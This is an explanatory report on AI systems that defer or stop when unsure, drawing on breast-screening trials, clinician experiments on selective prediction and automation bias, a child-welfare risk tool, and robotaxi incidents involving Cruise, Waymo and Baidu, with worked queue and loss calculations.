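The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the best single estimate, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The confidence interval runs from about 33 fewer interval cancers to about 17 more. The trial does show that a programme can drop the second radiologist from most scans without a large increase in missed cancers, at least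 when the remaining radiologist has the software's help.

### Abstention, triage and a second warning

These four studies tested different defaults, and the most ambitious of them has the weakest evidence:

| Study | What it tested | Did a radiologist read every scan? | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Abstention between two thresholds | No | Simulation on past scans |
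| CoDoC | Abstention learned from past decisions | No | Simulation on past scans |
| PRAIM | A "normal" tag and a second warning | Yes | Routine use, not randomised |
| MASAI | Triage to one or two radiologists, with help in finding cancers | Yes | Randomised trial |

In the simulations, the model decided the confident cases by itself, whereas in PRAIM and MASAI a radiologist could still catch its mistakes. MASAI therefore does not prove that leaving low-risk scans unread is safe.

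Both deployments also combined two changes. In MASAI, fewer scans went to a second radiologist and radiologists had help finding suspicious areas, so the two effects cannot be separated. The help is more likely to explain the additional cancers detected. The two parts are easier to separate in PRAIM because the researchers counted the cancers found after a warning.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But they made this calculation after the fact, and it counts only cancers that the programme found, so it omits any that the model and the radiologists all missed.

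### Are the additional cancers worth finding?

Screening finds some tumours that would never have caused symptoms. This is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery and other treatment they do not need. A warning system that makes radiologists look again at faint abnormalities could plausibly cause more of it.

PRAIM gives some reason for concern. About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some DCIS becomes invasive. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, a 68% increase, while invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be chance. Among the invasive cancers, the AI group had more of the least aggressive grade and fewer of the most aggressive.

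In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers this a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. It is more reassuring than a rise made up mostly of DCIS, but a small invasive tumour might also never have caused harm.

Interval cancers are a better test. A cancer that only the AI group's screening finds would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer, been found at the next screening round, or never caused symptoms. At the rates above, screening found about 74 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, so most of the other 60 or so must be cancers found a round early, overdiagnosis or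 chance. The AI group should have fewer cancers at the next round if these were found early, but not if they were overdiagnosed.

The same problem affects sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5% in MASAI. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Suppose a programme finds 265 cancers and misses 93, for a sensitivity of 74.0%. If it also finds 20 harmless tumours, its sensitivity rises to 75.4%, although it has caught no more dangerous ones.

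The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger or more advanced (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but the counts are too small to be conclusive, and Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at interval cancers in PRAIM after two to three years of follow-up.

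### Less attention to scans marked normal

A radiologist who sees the tag "normal" may look less carefully. Reading times in PRAIM are consistent with this. The median was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans with no tag and 99 seconds for scans in the safety net. Some of the difference is expected because normal scans are easier to read. The study did not record reading times without AI for comparison.

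The raw counts give a rough idea of the possible harm. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. The group without AI found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. At that higher rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers. The difference of 16 might be cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the tag, but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomised. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, they would be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after a warning. Those warnings were for other women's scans, though, so they would not have helped any woman whose cancer was missed because of a tag.

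Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias could be beneficial here, because radiologists would be less likely to recall healthy women whose scans the model tags as normal. But in the raw figures, the recall rate among scans tagged normal was slightly higher in the AI group.

MASAI is more reassuring. It reduced scrutiny far more directly, by removing the second radiologist from most scans, and still met its target for interval cancers. A programme that adopts such a system should still keep checking for missed cancers. If its radiologists stop reading low-risk scans altogether, it will learn of a missed cancer only when a woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

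### Programmes without the radiologists or the records

All of these results come from places that already had expert readers. In PRAIM, two radiologists read each scan, with a consensus conference as backup. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the radiologists in MASAI had moderate to high experience. He adds that the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and did not assess cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes.

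A country with few breast radiologists may find the 44% reduction in workload especially attractive, but it cannot assume that the change would be as safe there. If the remaining reader is inexperienced, removing the second one could do more harm than it did in Sweden. If nobody is available to read the scans that a model refers, deferral only delays a decision. The tuberculosis results also suggest that deferral is less useful where the available readers are much weaker than the model, as the learning-to-defer rule predicts.

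Training data can be as hard to obtain as radiologists. To train CoDoC for Britain, Dvijotham and colleagues used 60,755 cases with known outcomes. A programme can assemble such data only if it follows women up for years. Adapting an existing system takes less data. When the researchers applied the British and American model to a new American population, its accuracy dropped, but they report that 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the model and the radiologist. The result is promising, but it comes from a simulation, and 40 cases are too few to show how the system performs on rare kinds of cancer.

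Even in a country with good records, thresholds set on past scans may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 scans from five British screening services, then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new scans differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

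## How clinicians behave when told that the model defers

CoDoC and the other breast-screening simulations assumed that a radiologist reads a deferred scan as if no model existed. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the same assumption on clinicians who treat hospital patients. Clinicians who were told that the model was deferring to them chose fewer unnecessary treatments than those who saw its wrong predictions. But they missed as many necessary treatments as that group, and more than clinicians working without a model.

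### The experiment

The 259 participants were physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, which makes people severely short of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none.

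The researchers prepared 45 cases from real hospital patients, each with a medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses. Participants rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, and a rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. They then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

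Each participant decided three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them (selective prediction). When the tool hid a prediction, it displayed "the model defers to you". Participants in this group first had to confirm that they understood the message. The correct answer was that the model might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should make their own assessment.

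The model made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each patient. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 predictions for the tool to hide. Most were wrong, but the researchers allowed about 11% noise, so a few were correct. A real system has no access to the true diagnoses and has to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The near-perfect filter is useful because a poor result must then come from how people respond to deferral, not from deferring on the wrong cases.

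### Fewer unnecessary treatments, but no fewer missed ones

The table shows results for the 28 affected diagnoses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)\* | 55% (40–69) |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)\* | 41% (19–68) |
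| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)\* | 42% (31–53)\* |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67)\* | 62% (47–74) |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65)\* | 21% (10–39) |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

The middle column shows automation bias, which takes two forms. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not flag a problem. Clinicians who saw wrong predictions made more treatment errors of both kinds.

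Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. Out of 100 patients who needed a drug, 31 went without it when there was no model and 42 when the model deferred. Clinicians missed as many treatments after a neutral message as they did after seeing a score that usually, and wrongly, rated the condition unlikely.

The confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily, even where the difference between two rates is significant. Each rate is uncertain because the 28 diagnoses come from only 23 patients, some of whom are much harder to diagnose than others. This affects the difference between two rates less, because clinicians in every column judged the same patients. The statistical model allows for differences between patients and between clinicians.

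### How firm the finding is

Of the table's six comparisons between cases without AI and cases where the model deferred, only the increase in missed treatments is statistically significant. If deferral had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparisons are closely related, so the exact probability is different, but the result still needs to be replicated.

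The researchers chose the sample size to detect a 10-point drop in diagnostic accuracy, and they found no such drop when the model deferred. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the rise could be due to chance. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical image models, cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments when told that a model abstained. The diagnosis results are too weak to support that claim. But a statistically non-significant fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% does not show that accuracy recovered.

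Another weakness is that participants always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any later change. The order does not affect the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups, in which the rates of unnecessary treatment were 55% and 41%, and the rates of missed treatment were 41% and 42%. However, Jabbour and colleagues report significance tests only against the cases without AI, so even the 14-point difference between the groups has no published significance test.

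The experiment was also an online survey, so wrong answers could not harm patients. Clinicians may be more careful or more hurried with real patients. Most participants worked in university hospitals. The researchers excluded 13 people who had answered unusually quickly at odd hours and did not reply when asked to verify their medical training. Some participants saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it, but removing the repeats did not change the results.

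### The effect on all the patients' diagnoses

These figures cover only the diagnoses on which the model was mostly wrong. The model's accuracy on the other 107 was 91%, and both groups saw its predictions. Treatment accuracy on these diagnoses rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with selective prediction.

Clinicians' overall treatment accuracy, weighted by the size of the two sets, was about 73% without AI, 75% when they saw all the model's predictions and 77% with selective prediction, in which the model sometimes deferred.

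The gain came mostly from fewer unnecessary treatments. The reported figures imply that about a third of all 135 diagnoses, and about half of the 28 affected ones, were present. If so, clinicians missed about one in five necessary treatments both without AI and with selective prediction, while unnecessary treatments fell from about 26% to 20%. With selective prediction, clinicians missed fewer treatments for conditions the model recognised and more for conditions on which it deferred.

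Setting thresholds from old records can make a system defer too often, because clinicians make more errors after a deferral message than in cases without AI. Suppose a missed treatment is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary one and half the deferred patients have the disease. With the error rates from the cases without AI, the expected loss per deferral is 0.5 × 20 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 3.3. With the rates after a deferral message, it is 0.5 × 20 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 4.4. A designer who used the first figure would underestimate the loss by a quarter.

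### Why clinicians might miss more

When the model withheld a prediction, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have the condition. If so, they should have diagnosed and treated the condition less often, both in patients who had it and in patients who did not. The diagnoses fit this pattern, since missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false-positive diagnoses fell by 7, although neither change was significant. The treatments fit only half of this pattern, because unnecessary treatments did not fall.

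The knowledge check counts somewhat against this explanation, since participants had to select the statement that the model was offering no opinion. But people can know what a message means and still let it influence them. The model's silence was also a poor clue in this experiment, because about half of the conditions on which it gave no opinion were present.

The displayed predictions may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. For the 23 affected patients, the tool showed 41 predictions and hid 28, so a clinician typically saw one or two scores beside a deferral. A high score for heart failure could seem to explain the patient's breathlessness, and the clinician might stop looking for pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily.

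If this explanation is right, missed treatments should be most common when another condition has a high score, and should not increase when the tool hides all three scores. The overall rates combine these situations. A designer could avoid the problem by hiding every score for a patient whenever one is doubtful, but for these 23 patients that would also hide 41 predictions, most of them correct.

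Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that deferral made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Participants did rate the affected cases as harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. This explanation is the weakest of the three because the difference in ratings is small, and if analytical thinking simply made clinicians less accurate, unnecessary treatments should have risen too.

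The experiment cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the missing score, because nobody saw a blank space without a message. It also tested only one wording. A follow-up could randomly assign clinicians to see a blank space, the original message, or a prompt such as "pneumonia not assessed, please check".

### A deferral message that helped

In an earlier experiment, telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Animals that are camouflaged or far away can be hard to see.

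Each person judged 80 photographs on which a model had deferred. The researchers divided these among four conditions, which varied whether the person was told of the deferral and whether they saw the model's prediction. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. The next table gives people's accuracy. The right-hand column is calculated from the averages the researchers reported.

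| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. They were right 61.9% of the time, significantly more often than with no message (58.4%). Bondi and colleagues think that the message made people concentrate harder by signalling that the image was difficult, but they did not measure how long people looked at the images. Jabbour and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation, more effortful thinking, for why their clinicians did worse.

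Showing people the model's prediction reduced their accuracy because they and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to mislead, and seeing the prediction without a deferral notice lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People also followed the model more when they were less confident in their own judgement.

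This pattern is a problem for any system that passes on its doubtful cases together with its best guess, because those are the cases where the guess is least reliable and the person is least able to check it. In both experiments, people were more accurate on average when the tool hid doubtful predictions than when it showed them.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether people do better after a deferral than with no message or model. The wildlife task had only one question, so when the prediction was hidden, no other scores remained on the screen to distract people. That fits the idea that the displayed predictions caused the clinicians' omissions. But the participants, the task and the training also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The main wildlife results combine missed animals with false sightings, which could hide a shift from one error to the other.

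The wildlife experiment is better designed in one respect, because it mixed the four conditions instead of always starting with the cases without AI. But Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. They also gave the survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when told that the model had deferred, but their results across the four conditions differed somewhat from those of the other participants.

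### Catching wrong scores without a warning

People can sometimes correct a model without any message that it is unsure. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the tool wrong inputs, making some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

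If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with this label, and 57% of those where the recalculated score did not justify it. They were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, but they still followed it in most of those cases.

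Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose recalculated score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results supported their judgement, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

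De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later would not have that last advantage. The workers also had the authority to disagree, unlike an employee whose approval is a formality.

The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment also had the information they needed and had trained without the tool, yet wrong predictions still misled them. Hotline callers can describe things that no database contains, whereas the clinicians' model used much of the same evidence they did. Many of the hotline's wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, while the experimenters deliberately selected their model's worst predictions. The hotline study is retrospective and measures a score's correctness against another prediction, not against whether the child was safe.

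The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues also contains no evidence on deferral. The tool was designed to give no score when it had too little information, which was the case for 7.5% of reports. The researchers left those reports out of their analysis, so their results do not show whether workers treated a missing score as a sign of low risk.

### Experience, training and wording

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training could prevent the additional omissions, but they did not test this. Their exploratory comparison by experience weakly supports the idea. Among the 78 participants who had used decision-support tools in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 35% without AI and 37% (24–52) after a deferral. Among the 181 who had not, it rose from 30% to 43% (31–56).

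The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and the intervals overlap heavily. The difference also nearly disappears for missed diagnoses, which rose by 5 points among experienced users and 8 among the others. Experienced users were older and more likely to be physicians, but profession is unlikely to explain the difference, because missed treatments after a deferral rose by about 10 points both among physicians and among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

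Training clinicians in how AI works may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026) of physicians trained in AI literacy. *OmniMed-Jev* reports that biased or overconfident output still made clinicians less accurate after such training. That trial concerns wrong advice, though, and teaching clinicians what a deferral means might work better.

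Clinical experience seems to offer more protection against wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found that misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that more experienced participants relied less on AI and that time pressure increased reliance. However, experienced readers who rely less on AI may also ignore correct advice.

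How a system explains its abstentions can also affect how people treat its later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group got advice every time. The other group was told beforehand that the AI would make recommendations only when its input was judged beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions.

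The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where both groups got advice. Among people who considered themselves financial experts, the rate was 53.3% in the group with the selective adviser and 38.2% in the other group. Among the rest, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the self-described experts' greater openness to having less advice to weigh against their own judgement.

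On two earlier decisions, the group that always got advice saw the AI recommend an alternative even if their own choice was already good. This might have annoyed confident people and caused part of the difference. The experiment also varied the explanation and the silences together, so it does not isolate the effect of the wording.

Its main measure was whether people accepted advice, but the clinicians' problem arose on decisions where the model gave none. An adviser that sometimes gives no advice could make experts more willing to use the advice it does give, but also more likely to overlook whatever it did not assess.

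## Robotaxis that stop when unsure

When a model defers a case to a clinician, the hospital patient can usually wait a few minutes. A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, may block a lane other people need while it waits. Stopping is still the obvious default because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but the right place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco badly injured a woman by pulling over after a collision, when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, held up an ambulance and fire crews in the same city by remaining stopped.

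### What counts as a minimal risk condition

A robotaxi that stops when unsure should end up in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, gives the standard definition of the term and sets out six levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when something fails. A taxi with nobody at the wheel needs at least level 4, at which the car must handle the failure without anyone's help, as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as one city in ordinary weather.

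SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The trip may have to end because a part has failed or because the car is leaving the conditions it can handle. According to a note attached to the definition, where the car stops depends on the failure, the car's design and the road. The car may stop in its current path, move out of traffic, or drive itself back to the depot.

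Connected Automated Driving's European glossary entry *minimal risk condition* allows similarly varied responses. A car with a minor fault in one sensor might move to the hard shoulder of a highway and turn on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle might stop at once if its forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances to objects ahead, is damaged.

This flexibility is reasonable, because a car that can no longer detect its surroundings should not keep driving to find a parking space. But the definition concerns only the risk of a crash, so a car that blocks an ambulance can still meet it. This is one reason a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state.

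### An objection to the definition

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the definition to have a floor. In an essay for Stanford CIS (2022), Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, he asked whether a car that stops in an active traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition. His answer depends on why it stopped there. He distinguishes the condition a car can attain, given the state of its driving system, from the condition people should expect of it. The expected condition takes account of the road and the rest of the vehicle but ignores any limits of the driving system itself. Smith works through three cases:

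| What happens | What the car can attain | What people should expect | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | A stop in the lane | A stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road | A stop in the lane | A stop in the lane | No |
| A deer destroys critical sensors | A stop in the lane | A stop on the shoulder | Yes |

In the deer case, stopping in the lane may be the car's best available option, because it can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Smith still counts this as a failure of the driving system, since the engine, the brakes and the road would have allowed the car to leave the lane. He does not think such a failure always deserves blame. His minimum standard is that a car should stop outside active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

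Smith argues that without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, the distinction between levels 3 and 4 disappears. If that condition is whatever state a car can reach in its current condition, every car that manages to stop has reached it. A car that could only stop in its lane would then qualify as level 4, although such a car has long been engineers' standard example of level 3.

The proposal requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and Smith himself raises the difficulty of deciding which side a brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes, belongs on. A manufacturer could appear to have fewer driving-system failures by counting more parts as belonging to the rest of the vehicle. The difficulty is not new, however, because J3016 already draws such a line for other purposes.

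The definition does not seem to have changed since Smith wrote. In March 2026, SAE's catalogue still showed the April 2021 edition and listed no successor. The international version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has been marked "to be revised" since October 2025. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay from December 2025, that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets. Changing the name would not by itself specify where a car has to stop.

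### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, give this sequence:

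1. The Cruise car braked just before the impact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour, and ran into the woman.
2. The car stopped with her underneath it. Its software had detected a collision but classified it as one against the side of the car.
3. For a collision of that kind, the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic, so the car moved off again.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped for good.

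Exponent found that a camera on the car had captured the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in a filing that a program could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay still. New software fixed this by keeping the car stationary in more kinds of collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

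Pulling over is a sensible default after a scraped door, because it clears the lane. After an unexplained impact, however, somebody may be under the car, and pulling over could drag them. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the probability that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Very few cars could rule that out with enough confidence in the seconds after a collision, so staying put is the better default until somebody has looked.

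The Cruise car defaulted to its response because its software had made a definite but wrong classification of the crash, not because confidence was low. A rule that triggers only at low confidence would not have helped unless the software had assigned low confidence to the type of collision.

The crash is also a problem for Smith's floor, because a car that always tries to leave the lane would have done what the Cruise car did. Smith could reply that a trapped person is part of the driving environment and so a reason to stay in the lane. That would fix the definition, but a car would still have to detect the person before it could apply the exception.

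Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Someone reading a crash report that ends at the first impact would blame the human driver who hit the woman and would not learn that the robotaxi's default behavior then dragged her.

### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days later, says that a car may also request confirmation of its choice from a person before it crosses. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

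J3016 calls this kind of help remote assistance. A person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, but the car still does all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. When somebody answers within seconds, the check delays the passengers and the traffic behind them very little.

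During the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged that slow answers had in some cases added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the disruption on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

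According to the same account, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That seems too high for a count of separate cars, because Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in the same month over a different fault, and half of its vehicles would have had to stall in one city. The figure may count stoppages, with some cars stalling more than once.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers to the hotline that police, firefighters and paramedics call when a robotaxi is in their way. These callers are the people best placed to report that a stopped car is doing harm. City officials called the company's response times unacceptable and cited one case in which a response took almost an hour.

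Much of the disruption fell on people who had never hired a robotaxi, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. City officials objected to having their crews clear the cars away, and Waymo agreed that it relied on those crews too much. Smith argues that first responders in cities like San Francisco are in effect subsidising the companies.

A car waiting for confirmation may not be in a minimal risk condition. It is still on its trip and should move again in a few seconds. But if nobody answers for ten minutes, it affects the street just as a broken-down car would. Earlier in 2025, Smith had written that he did not know what a Waymo car does while it waits. If it keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he considers it level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The blackout suggests that at least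 some of the cars paused.

Waymo could avoid this by giving each request a time limit. If no answer came within, say, 30 seconds, the car would look for a place to pull over. This would not help a car blocked in by traffic, but the later instruction to park suggests that many of the cars could leave the lane.

### Why the queue grew so fast

At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, so any calculation has to use assumed numbers. Suppose 800 cars are on the road in a blackout, and each can drive for 3 minutes before it needs a confirmation. Suppose also that the company has 70 remote staff, and each takes 30 seconds to handle a request.

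The staff can answer 140 requests a minute. If no car had to queue, each would send a request every 3.5 minutes, including the 30 seconds for the answer, and the fleet would send about 229 a minute, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue send no new requests, so it stops growing when enough cars are in it to bring the fleet's rate down to 140 a minute.

At that point, a car's average time from one request to the next is 800/140, or about 5.7 minutes. The car drives for 3 of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.7. At any moment, about 420 cars are driving and nearly half of the fleet is standing still, with about 70 cars getting an answer and 310 waiting for one.

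The next table repeats the calculation for other intervals. It uses averages and leaves out the short queues that form when several requests happen to arrive together.

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars standing still, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 38 |
| 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 62 |
| 5 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 100 |
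| 3 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 380 |
| 2 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 520 |
| 1 minute | 4.7 minutes | 660 |

When the interval is about 5.2 minutes or longer, the staff can keep up, and each stop lasts only as long as the answer takes. At shorter intervals, each additional request lengthens the wait for everyone. A company that had experienced only the conditions in the top two rows would have little warning of the others. Waymo in fact reported that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages.

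The company would also be tempted to cut its staff based on an ordinary day. With one request per hour of driving, the fleet sends about 13 a minute, which keeps 7 people busy. The cars run into problems at different times and places, so the total varies little. If the requests are independent, the company will see more than 30 in one minute only about once a month, and 20 staff could handle 40 a minute. With only 20 staff, though, the blackout would leave 680 of the 800 cars stopped.

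A blackout makes all the cars unsure at the same time, so their requests are no longer independent. The rules for when a model should abstain treat each case separately and assign a fixed penalty to abstaining, but the right penalty for one car's request depends on how many other cars are making requests. A threshold that is right in normal conditions can therefore be badly wrong an hour later, even though neither the model nor the intersection in front of the car has become worse.

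Real queues can be worse than this one. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one answer in five goes to a blocked car, which must then send another request, the staff give only 112 useful answers a minute, and the number of stopped cars rises from 380 to 464. If no answers are wasted but each takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, perhaps because dark intersections are harder to judge through a camera, the number rises from 380 to 590.

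Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies are poor at prioritizing requests when they get too many. The order matters when cars block each other, because answering the car at the front may free five behind it. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training, but it would not say when it would have more capacity.

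California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that California will also require operators to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and will let local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area electronically. The first rule would have helped the officials who waited on the hotline, but a company could comply by assigning more people to answer the phones, without moving its cars. The second addresses blocked streets more directly, if the cars can obey the order without a person's help.

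### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

More staff would not help if the cars could not contact them. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Press accounts attributed the stoppage to lost communication, but the police reported a "system malfunction" without identifying the part that failed.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the cars lost a central service or mobile connection they depended on, more remote staff would not have helped. In the example above, the number of answers per minute would fall to zero, and all 800 cars would have stopped within 3 minutes. If instead a fault in the onboard software stopped each car, a better connection would not have helped either.

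Each car needs local control, so that if it loses its connection it can still find a reasonable place to stop with its own sensors and computer. Level 4 already implies this, since a car that needs a person or a distant server to stop safely isn't handling the failure by itself. But a stop in the lane satisfies the definition in J3016, so a car could comply with the standard and still block the road. Smith's floor would rule that out if the car and the road were otherwise sound.

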